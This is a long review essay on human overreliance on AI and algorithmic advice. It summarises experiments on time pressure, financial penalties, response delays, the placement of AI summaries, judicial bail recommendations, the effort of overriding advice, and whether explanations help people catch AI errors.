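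Time pressure hurt people without AI the most, lowering their scores by 15 points out of 100. Shaw and Nave did not find that AI protected people from time pressure in their timed puzzles, but their participants had to open the chatbot themselves, while participants in the alien doctor task were shown the advice.

The first experiment, with 159 people, shows that the effects of pressure can outlast it. Participants worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Those who started without timers worked faster in their second shift without timers than in their first. They had apparently learned to work fast in between and didn't slow down again, though practice could also account for some of the lasting speed. This carryover makes it hard to compare the same person with and without pressure, and may be why the rise in overreliance in this experiment (from 51% to 56% for people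 who saw the advice first) was too small to rule out chance.

Participants who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. The less overreliant group scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other group generally did not beat the AI. This is partly true by definition, because people who follow less bad advice make fewer mistakes. But most of the advantage remained when the researchers classified people by their first ten minutes and scored them on their last ten.

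Having to answer before seeing the advice also affected the two halves differently. Among people under pressure who received a mix of assistance, the overreliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles if they saw the advice first and 70% if they had to answer first. The other half scored about the same either way but took longer when they answered first. Swaroop and colleagues found this pattern by exploring their data after the experiment, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. They suggest that software could identify people who overrely and slow down only those people, and only on hard cases. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly, so the software would probably have to use data on how people behave.

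Later work helps explain why time pressure sometimes lowers reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, compares two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation first, and people with less time were less likely to depart from it. Cao and colleagues had people make their own decision first, and people with less time were less likely to change it to match the AI. In both cases, hurried people may have stuck with whatever came first, which psychologists call anchoring.

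This would explain much of the increase in overreliance among the alien doctors who saw the advice first. It would also fit the pathologists, who saw the AI's estimate together with the image. It is harder to reconcile with the results for the alien doctors who answered first, since they followed slightly more bad advice under pressure, not less. But their timers covered both the first answer and the chance to revise it. People who rush their first answer may have little faith in it, whereas shortening only the revision gives them less time to be persuaded.

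### Bonuses and penalties

Employers can put pressure on workers with penalties for mistakes as well as with deadlines, and a penalty ought to make checking more worthwhile. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared the two kinds of pressure in a study of 302 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person worked under three sets of rules. The basic set paid a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer. Another also took away 80 cents for each wrong answer, and the third paid the 50 cents only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. Under all three, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer.

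With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's verdict, but their accuracy hardly changed. The task probably left little room for improvement, because people typically get only about 55% of these reviews right, and Haduong and Smith had chosen reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. A larger penalty for errors makes checking worthwhile only if checking might find them.

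The time limit lowered accuracy. People took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 under the basic rule, although they could have used another ten seconds without losing the bonus. One participant admitted going along with the AI in the timed cases but looking for typing errors in the others.

Haduong and Smith conclude that rushed people relied more on the AI, but their figures are less clear. They measured how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and how often people kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong. Heavier reliance should raise the first rate and lower the second. In the groups that also saw explanations of the AI's verdict, both rates fell under the time limit, so people seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. This is uncertain, because pressure had a statistically significant effect only on overall accuracy,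 not on either rate.

Higher stakes may increase overreliance. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deferred more often to wrong advice, although this was only a trend. The penalty for misjudged hotel reviews had a similar effect in two of the three groups, where people kept fewer of their right answers when the AI disagreed. *Raising the Stakes* also found that people who deliberated for longer rejected more advice, both wrong and right, so longer deliberation was associated with less reliance overall but not with better judgement about when to rely. Doubting the advice probably also makes people take longer to decide, which may explain some of this association.

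The hotel review results are also consistent with the idea that financial incentives do little without feedback. Like the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues offered a prize for accuracy, these participants didn't learn after each decision whether they had been right.

Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a larger experiment on penalties, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in which 400 people count objects in pictures, with and without an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A correct answer earns 25 cents and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September 2026, lists an end date of 7 October and contains no results yet.

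Someone who always copied the AI in this trial would earn an average of 12.5 cents per picture under the lowest penalty and about 4 cents under the highest, so copying always beats not answering. The software records separately whether people look at the advice and whether they adopt it, which will help distinguish those who ignore the AI from those who consult it and disagree. The trial won't measure how time constraints affect reliance, despite its title, because everyone has the same time limit and only the penalty varies.

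### When is it sensible to rely more?

A hurried person has good reason to rely more on a machine, because her time is more valuable and her own judgement is probably worse than usual, while the machine's accuracy is unchanged.

The pathologists' results allow a rough estimate of how much more weight on the AI the second reason justifies. If the AI's typical error is the same as that of a pathologist without a countdown, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI is 0.5. The countdown raised the pathologists' average error by about 13%, which raises their error variance by about 27% and the best weight to 0.56. The weight they actually gave the AI also rose by 0.06, from 0.48 to 0.54. Assuming unrelated errors is generous, because people and software that look at the same image will often make the same mistakes. Still, a rise in reliance under pressure is not in itself a sign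 of bias.

The benefit of seeing advice first depends on how many patients are waiting and how much harm mistakes do. At the average speeds in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, a person under time pressure who sees the advice first will treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points. A person who answers before seeing the advice will treat about 22 aliens and score about 17 points. The faster person also loses more points through poor prescriptions, about 8 compared with 5. Seeing the advice first is therefore better unless a lost point does more than twice as much harm as a gained point does good. If only 20 aliens need treatment, both people can treat them all in the time, so the extra speed achieves nothing.

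Relying more on automated advice is a mistake when there is no real need to hurry. The people who judged hotel reviews in 20 seconds when they had 30 gained nothing by finishing early, and the participants playing alien doctors who kept working fast after the timers were gone may have given up accuracy for no reason. The opposite mistake is also possible, since participants with short queues in Snyder and colleagues' study would have earned more by accepting good advice faster.

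Which advice people accept more readily also matters. Ideally, a busy person would save time on the cases where the machine is most likely to be right and keep checking the rest. The overreliant alien doctors needed to slow down on hard puzzles, but not on easy ones. Someone who accepts all advice a little more readily saves as much time on dangerous cases as on easy ones.

The person in a hurry may not be the one harmed by the errors. A caseworker with a long list may check less than the families on it would want. Snyder and colleagues paid participants for quality as well as speed, so their results may not apply to workplaces that count only cases closed.

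## Does it matter how fast the machine answers and how easy it is to accept?

In Snyder and colleagues' joke experiment, one click both revealed the algorithm's pick and selected it. Participants might have behaved differently if the pick had taken ten seconds to appear or they had needed to explain every rejection. Delays change how much people trust a machine's answer, but trust rose in some experiments and fell in others. The effect of making overrides harder is also difficult to measure, because a person who has to explain an override may worry about blame as well as effort.

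### Slow predictions from people and algorithms

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined being admissions officers who had to predict how well students would do. They read that a prediction had arrived quickly or slowly, in phrases such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was. Some read that the predictions came from a colleague, and others that an algorithm called StatCast made them.

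The table shows how a slow response changed people's ratings, in standardised units where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign means that people thought less of slow predictions than of fast ones:

| Study | Prediction | From a person | From an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students' success | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| 2 | Sales | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| 3 | Sales | +0.85 | −0.14 |
| 4a and 4b | Students' success, staff absence | +0.67 and +0.43 | Not significant |
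| 5 | Football results | n/a | −0.26 |
| 7 | Football results | n/a | −0.39 |

Answering slowly lowered the algorithm's accuracy rating much less than answering quickly lowered the human colleague's. On the seven-point scale in Study 3, the algorithm's rating fell from 4.91 to 4.69 and the colleague's from 4.85 to 3.34, so people still thought a slow algorithm far more accurate than a fast person.

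The penalty for slowness grew as people saw more of the algorithm. In Study 5, 236 people each rated 12 football predictions that were either all fast or all slow. The slow algorithm scored 0.44 points lower than the fast one on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last. A worker who consults the same slow system every day might therefore lose confidence in it even if its accuracy never changes.

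Study 6 suggests that slow predictions lower trust, rather than fast ones raising it. Its 200 participants said they were more likely to disregard a slow prediction and ask a colleague instead. Another 50 people, who were told nothing about the algorithm's speed, answered much like those who read about a fast one.

In Study 7, Efendić and colleagues showed 200 participants 12 football predictions, each randomly labelled with a response time of either about one to three seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. Each participant chose three predictions and earned five pence for every one that came true. They picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time. Americans, who knew less about the English league, favoured fast predictions more than the British did (67.6% compared with 59.3%). People may rely more on speed when they have little else to judge a prediction by.

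Efendić and colleagues attribute the results to how people interpret effort. In Study 3, 81% of participants said predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took a slow response as a sign of effort in both cases, but they associated more effort with a better prediction only when the prediction came from a human.

This explains why a delay doesn't improve people's ratings of an algorithm's predictions, but not why it lowers them. If effort makes no difference to an algorithm's accuracy, people should rate its slow and fast predictions equally. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that people might take slowness as a sign of a bug.

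Two studies of 100 people each also tested the explanation directly by varying how difficult the prediction was. Participants read that nine or ten useful pieces of information were available, which made the prediction easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. When the task was difficult, slow predictions seemed more accurate to them than fast ones. But people still reacted differently to delays by humans and by algorithms, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In a supplementary study, people thought slow predictions from an algorithm of average expertise were more accurate than fast ones. The penalty for slowness therefore depends on the situation, in ways the theory only partly explains.

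### Waiting for the answer

Efendić and colleagues' participants only read about delays, but Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, made people wait. In online and in-person experiments, participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm was slower, participants followed a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less.

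*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports interviews in which people said they had often used the time to think about the task and compare their own way of making an estimate with the algorithm's. Barber, one of Park's co-authors, argues that a word processor should respond quickly, but that a delay may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps someone decide on parole.

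These results can be consistent with Efendić and colleagues' because trusting a machine's answers is different from being able to tell good answers from bad. Suppose people follow 70% of a good algorithm's answers and 50% of a bad one's when both respond instantly. If a delay only makes people less trusting, the figures might fall to 60% and 40%. The gap would still be 20 points, so people would be no better at telling the two algorithms apart. If a delay gives people time to think, the figures might become 75% and 45%. The average would still be 60%, but the gap would grow to 30 points. Efendić and colleagues measured trust, and their participants had little information for judging which predictions were right. Park and colleagues compared algorithms of different quality, so they could see whether people became better at distinguishing them.

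The findings still conflict in part. Park and colleagues' participants followed the good algorithm more when it was slow, while Efendić and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite. The type of task may be part of the reason. Efendić and colleagues expect delays to raise trust in tasks that people consider hard for an algorithm, and they mention image recognition as one that was hard at the time. But more trust should have made people follow the bad algorithm more as well. They followed it less when it was slow, and time to think is a better explanation for that.

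A third experiment also used real delays. Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion in Fast and Slow Thinking Tasks*, gave 116 students advice from an AI that answered after a short or a long delay. Students showed less algorithm aversion when the AI took longer, in both intuitive and deliberate tasks. This fits the idea that experiencing a delay affects people differently from reading about one. However, people who are less averse to advice may accept more bad advice along with the good.

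Chatbot users also seem to like a pause. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had people use a language model for creative tasks and for advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. The 240 participants rated slower responses as more useful and intelligent, according to Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper. Yet the same model produced answers of the same quality at every speed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You*.

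These ratings do not show that people used the time to think about the answers. Someone judging an image can study it while the algorithm works, but someone who has asked a chatbot to write something may have nothing to do except wait. The pause could increase overreliance if it also makes wrong answers seem more thoughtful, though ratings of usefulness can't establish that.

In Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić proposes that managers adjust an algorithm's response time so that their staff trust it more. This could help staff who ignore good advice. But a manager would need to know whether a delay raises or lowers trust in that task. Greater trust would also make staff more likely to accept the algorithm's mistakes.

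Deliberately delaying the machine's answer also slows the work. Suppose the "normal" tag in the German mammography programme took 20 seconds to appear. Radiologists who waited for it before looking would more than double their median reading time of 16 seconds. If they read the mammogram during the delay, most would finish before the tag appeared, too late to save them time.

### Reading the summary first or last

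A delay can therefore change the order in which people see the evidence and the machine's answer. An interface can do the same without a delay by putting the answer above or below the evidence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the AI summaries that Amazon shows with its customer reviews.

The 278 participants imagined buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read the seller's description and gave a rating on a five-point scale. They then saw either an AI summary or four customer reviews, rated the product again, saw the other, and gave a final rating. Wang and colleagues edited real summaries to produce a positive and a negative version of each, so a summary could contradict the reviews.

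The table shows how many points people's attitude to the product moved towards the summary when they read it. The figures come from Wang and colleagues' regression, for someone whose previous rating was average:

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

People moved about twice as far when they saw the summary before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people saw them first or second. When the two disagreed, the reviews moved people about 0.7 points further than the summary did.

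Wang and colleagues conclude that negative summaries are more persuasive than positive ones, which fits earlier research on reviews. Another possible explanation is that people already liked the product after reading the seller's description, so a positive summary had little room to raise their rating on a five-point scale.

The participants also seem to have underestimated the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Being helpful and being influential aren't quite the same, however, since someone may change her mind because of a summary and still find the reviews more helpful for their details.

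In this task, the summary had less influence on participants who had already read the evidence. They had also committed to two ratings by then, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. The task had no right answer, so the results don't show whether people relied on the summary too much. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, which did have right answers, people under time pressure also followed more bad advice if they saw it before answering.

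The effect of placement could be larger in a real shop. Wang and colleagues made everyone read both the summary and the reviews, but they cite a Pew Research Center finding that people click on fewer search results when an AI summary appears above them. A shopper who stops after the summary never sees the reviews that might have corrected it. But the edited summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are, which may have made them more persuasive than real ones.

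### A recommendation that told judges nothing new

A recommendation can also influence people who already have the prediction behind it. Albright could study this because Kentucky introduced predictions and recommendations at different times. After an arrest, a court officer scored the person's risk of missing court or being arrested again on a checklist of 0 to 24 points. The officer then phoned a judge, who could learn whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided within a few minutes whether to demand money for release.

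In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. If recommendations influence judges only by conveying a prediction, judges who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before.

The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points more than the share for high-risk defendants. Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases but include less than three months from before the law took effect.

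She also compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, who have almost the same score. Before the law, those just below were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants just above the cut-off.

Part of this increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated how often they had already done so by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label there affected decisions about 80% as much before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20% or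 so reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the 30% to 40% increase mentioned earlier.

She also examined defendants accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a checklist to see that they are low risk, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

### Who takes the blame for a mistake?

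Albright's explanation is that people can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for the visible mistake with whoever made the recommendation.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a judge's dislike of demanding money averages 15 units, because she dislikes jailing people who can't pay. Her dislike of being blamed when someone she released misbehaves is 100 units. She will release a defendant only if his risk of misbehaving is below 15%, since 15% of 100 is 15. If the recommendation reduces the blame, so that her dislike of it falls to 60 units, she will release anyone whose risk is below 25%. She would then release a defendant with a 20% risk whom she would previously have asked for money, although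 her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

There are real examples of this kind of blame. Albright describes judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Those calls were partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

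But the Kentucky data can't show that fear of blame was the reason. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. The law also required judges to give a reason if they departed from the recommendation. Either could have increased releases even if judges didn't fear blame. The data are strong evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but much weaker evidence about what else they do.

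Albright mentions two other studies with similar findings. Hausman found that US immigration officials released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although its predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that judges gave longer prison sentences when a calculation mistake had made the recommended sentence too high, and shorter ones when a mistake had made it too low. The sentencing study comes closer to showing overreliance, because the recommendations were wrong by the guidelines' own rules.

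In Kentucky it is harder to say which recommendations were wrong. The law recommended leniency in 90% of cases, while judges had been lenient in only 32%. To match their existing practice, it would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The legislature therefore used the recommendation to ask for more releases. Albright measures how far judges followed it, but not whether the people they released came back to court.

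### When overriding takes more effort than accepting

Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". Adding the 15-point increase to the original 31% suggests that they still overrode it in roughly half of the cases where it applied. Having to give a spoken reason did little to deter them. Judges who thought little of the recommendation may have learned which words to say.

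Requiring a written explanation for each override could have a larger effect. The insurance reviewer, for example, loses $50 if a claim ends wrongly, whether she accepted a bad recommendation or rejected a good one. If overriding takes no effort, she should override whenever she is more than 50% sure that the software is wrong. If writing a reason takes $5 worth of her time, the threshold rises to 55%. If every override also leads to a long discussion with her manager, bringing the total cost to $25, it rises to 75%. A reviewer who faces no such effort but considers a wrong override three times as bad as a wrong acceptance would also have a 75% threshold, so effort and blame can produce identical behaviour.

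The effort of overriding the software can also stop her from looking for its mistakes. With software that was wrong in 9% of cases, her $2 check was just worth making, because it saved her $2.25 on average. If each error she finds now costs her $6 in paperwork, the check saves only $1.98, so she stops checking. The share of claims decided wrongly then doubles from 4.5% to 9%, even though the rule may have been intended only to discourage careless overrides.

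Organisations can save reviewers time by asking for explanations only when they override a recommendation. If a reviewer overrides 30 of 1,000 recommendations and each explanation takes a minute, she spends half an hour writing. If she had to explain her acceptances too, she would spend almost 17 hours. But when she explains only her overrides, the organisation doesn't learn how she reached the other 970 decisions, or whether she looked at those claims at all.

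People don't always accept everything a machine suggests, even when accepting is easy. Radiologists at Changi General Hospital, for example, removed findings from almost half of the AI's draft reports. A default answer is riskier when people can accept it by doing nothing but have to start again if they reject it.

Unequal effort can also be useful if one mistake is much worse than the other. The German mammography programme's safety net adds effort only to the decision that could miss a cancer. A radiologist gets no similar alert when she recalls a woman whose examination the AI tagged as normal. The extra effort affects so few examinations that it adds little to the radiologists' total reading time.

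## Does it matter whether people can see how the machine reached its answer?

The safety-net alert in the German mammography programme marks the suspicious area on the image. The radiologist can see where to look, but she may not know how the software turns images into scores, what in this image set off the alert, or how often such alerts are right. All three gaps are forms of opacity, and each calls for a different disclosure:

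| What she doesn't know | What would tell her | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | A description of its data and method | Whether it is right about this mammogram |
| Why it gave this answer | An explanation of this case | How often it is wrong |
| How often it is right | Its record on similar cases, or a reliable probability | What to look for in this image |

### Describing how the system works

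Describing how an algorithm works can make people rely on it more, though a short description may do as much as a long one. Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, gave participants two sales forecasts, one from a product manager and one from a data scientist who had built an algorithm. Participants reported how much weight they had put on each, out of a total of 100%.

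The main analysis of the first experiment covers 196 people. Those who read an explanation of how the algorithm worked spent 153 seconds on the text, compared with 91 seconds for those whose text left it out. Yet both groups gave the algorithm almost the same weight (56.8% and 55.7%).

The second experiment had 90 participants and three versions of the text. People who learned only that the data scientist used an algorithm gave it 47.2% of the weight. A short account of how it worked raised this to 59.9%, and a much longer account, with examples and summaries, raised it to 58.5%.

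Pinzger concludes that disclosure increases reliance only up to a point. The increase in the second experiment is fairly clear, but the evidence for a limit is weaker. The difference between the short and long accounts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.94), and the longer one could plausibly have added as many as 8 points or taken away as many as 11.

The first experiment gives some support for a limit. Even the people who didn't read the account learned slightly more about the algorithm than the least informed group in the second experiment, and they already gave it about 56% of the weight. A sentence or two about the algorithm may produce most of the effect, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

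This doesn't mean that people should have relied on the algorithm more. Pinzger measured only how much weight they gave its forecasts, and a description of the algorithm's method doesn't show how accurate those forecasts are.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation is available can make people wrongly feel they understand an algorithm, which can lead them to rely on it without good reason. But a general description can also be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Epstein and colleagues on software that labels fake news. Explaining how the software worked made people less willing to share false articles, although it didn't increase their trust in the labels.

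### When does an explanation make checking cheaper?

Explaining a single answer could help more directly, by exposing a mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose between accepting the AI's answer, checking it and doing the task themselves. People will often just accept the answer if checking it takes about as much effort as the task itself, but an explanation reduces this overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

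The insurance reviewer stopped checking because a check cost $2 and saved only $1.50 on average. If the software pointed to the line in the file that led to its recommendation, and this cut the cost of a check to $1, she would start checking again, and the share of claims decided wrongly would fall from 3% to 1.5%. If it instead gave her a page of reasons that took $1.80 worth of her time to verify, she still wouldn't check, because each check would cost more than it saved.

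Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 people who had to find the way out of mazes. An AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and if the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small ones, which people could easily solve themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect. When they replaced the drawing with written directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong exit.

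In a maze experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, although participants didn't learn during the main task whether they were right. Bonuses and penalties without feedback had little effect on the radiologists and the people judging hotel reviews. A likely reason for the difference is that someone who makes the effort to trace a path through a maze can be certain of having found a mistake.

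This certainty also limits how far the result applies. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer is right, but a highlighted patch on a scan doesn't prove there is a tumour. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more, whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because the explanations don't let the person verify the answer.

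### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also change how likely a person thinks an error is. If fluent reasons convince the reviewer that the software is wrong in 1% of cases instead of 3%, she will expect a check to save only 50 cents, so she won't check even if it costs $1.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested prose explanations on 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people in census records earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group. Each participant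 made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), and the somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Marusich and colleagues expected the most persuasive explanations to increase reliance the most, but reliance seemed to drop again in that group, perhaps because people found the language unconvincing.

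An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. If people had followed right and wrong predictions more often by the same amount, they should have become slightly more accurate. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following both 5 points more often would raise accuracy by 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). The experiment had only 80 people per group, so it could easily have missed a gain that small. It gives better evidence that the explanations didn't help much than that they did harm.

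People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations also took the longest to respond, again in an exploratory analysis. But the explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only once the whole explanation was visible. At the average speed in the experiment, a 100-word explanation would take about six seconds to appear. The recorded times therefore leave out part of the time that every type of explanation added, although people could have used some of that missing time to study the table of facts.

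### Separating the answer from the explanation

Most experiments show the AI's answer and its explanation together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented them one at a time to 27 master's students solving visual puzzles, in which they chose the pattern that completed a grid. The students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's answer.

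| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of their answers were right both before and after they saw the explanation. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a modest benefit of the explanation.

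Cohen and colleagues then gave harder puzzles of the same kind to 100 students in five groups. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students without AI solved 24.6%, and the groups with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities to its answer made no significant difference.

The students corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, though the differences between the groups with AI could be due to chance (p = 0.055). To correct an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and find the right one, so a student who chose a different wrong answer neither overrelied on the AI nor corrected it.

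The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In this study, 80 students in four groups answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six:

| What students saw | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
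| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanation were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only its answer. About 16 of those points came from following more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones, so the explanation mainly reduced underreliance. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

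The improvement in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on corrections is harder to assess because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which may be a copying error.

### Does the cost of checking explain the results?

The condition that Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed fits most of these findings. In the experiment on students' grades and people's incomes, even an easy-to-read explanation couldn't show whether the prediction was right, since a student with good study habits may still fail. In the visual puzzles, people had to translate a written explanation back into shapes before they could check it, much like the written directions in the mazes. In the logic questions, they could compare each step of the explanation with the text.

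But the logic questions are also a problem for the theory. Vasconcelos and colleagues give reading comprehension as an example of a task where following an explanation takes about as much effort as finding the answer, so explanations shouldn't help much. The expert's explanations helped much less than the AI's on the same questions, so the type of task can't be the only thing that determines how much an explanation helps. The AI's explanations may have been clearer, or its mistakes easier to spot. The visual and logic studies also used different AI models, so Cohen and colleagues can't isolate the cause.

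Other research suggests that explanations help when they give people something to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies, which readers can notice without solving the whole problem.

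Having a source may not be enough if checking it is hard work. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied on an AI's answers more when they had a language model's explanation than when they had only the source document. This also happened with lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of a document. The paper speculates that people may prefer to accept an easy answer when checking it is difficult.

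### Who reads the explanations?

An explanation can't help anyone find a mistake unless they read it. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to decide whether statements about food were facts or myths. For each of ten statements, participants could look at an answer from ChatGPT and then open a short explanation. Four of the ten answers were wrong. ChatGPT had got only three of the study's 30 statements wrong, so the researchers reversed six of its correct answers to create more errors.

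On average, people looked at the answer for 30% of statements and the explanation for 23%, so they opened the explanation about three quarters of the times they saw the answer. They took about 14 seconds to decide after opening it.

A questionnaire also measured participants' vigilance, the habit of gathering information carefully before deciding, and buckpassing, the habit of leaving decisions to others. Each extra point of vigilance on a 12-point scale was associated with 0.5 more seconds spent on an explanation, and each extra point of buckpassing with 0.4 fewer. These differences are small; someone at the top of the vigilance scale would spend only about six seconds longer than someone at the bottom. People who said they knew little about nutrition spent about four seconds longer than those who said they knew a lot.

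The extra reading doesn't seem to have produced better decisions, since accuracy did not differ significantly between people with different decision-making styles. The explanations may be partly why. For most of the wrong answers, Mei and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for arguments people might use to support the false claim, so a careful reader would have found a plausible case for the wrong answer and no evidence to check it against.

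When the machine's answer was wrong, people who looked at it were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't look. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. Wrong answers probably misled people, but these gaps don't measure the effect exactly, because people chose when to look and may have looked when they were already unsure.

### Knowing how often the system is right

People can sometimes use an answer well without being able to check it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes Fok and Weld's argument on these grounds, and points out that a plain summary of a system's accuracy can be more useful than an explanation of one answer. A loan officer who learns that her software is often wrong about seasonal businesses can't tell from this whether its latest recommendation is right, but she knows to give more weight to her interview with the owner of a ski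 shop. The child-welfare screeners who overrode miscalculated scores also had their own information to rely on.

An overall accuracy figure can be misleading, however. Cohen and colleagues told the 27 students in their first study that the AI was right about 76% of the time. A later analysis covered 206 answers, apparently all from puzzles where the student had first disagreed with the AI. The percentages they report imply that the AI was right in only about 52% of these. A student who assumed it was 76% likely to be right in a disagreement would have trusted it too much.

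The same problem can arise in any job where people are often right without the machine's help. When the person and the machine are both right, they agree, so the cases where they disagree exclude many of the machine's correct answers. To decide whether to override the machine, a person needs to know how often it is right when the two disagree.

A probability for each answer is more specific, but it helps only if it is reliable. In the logic study, the AI often gave very high probabilities to answers that were wrong, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answers.

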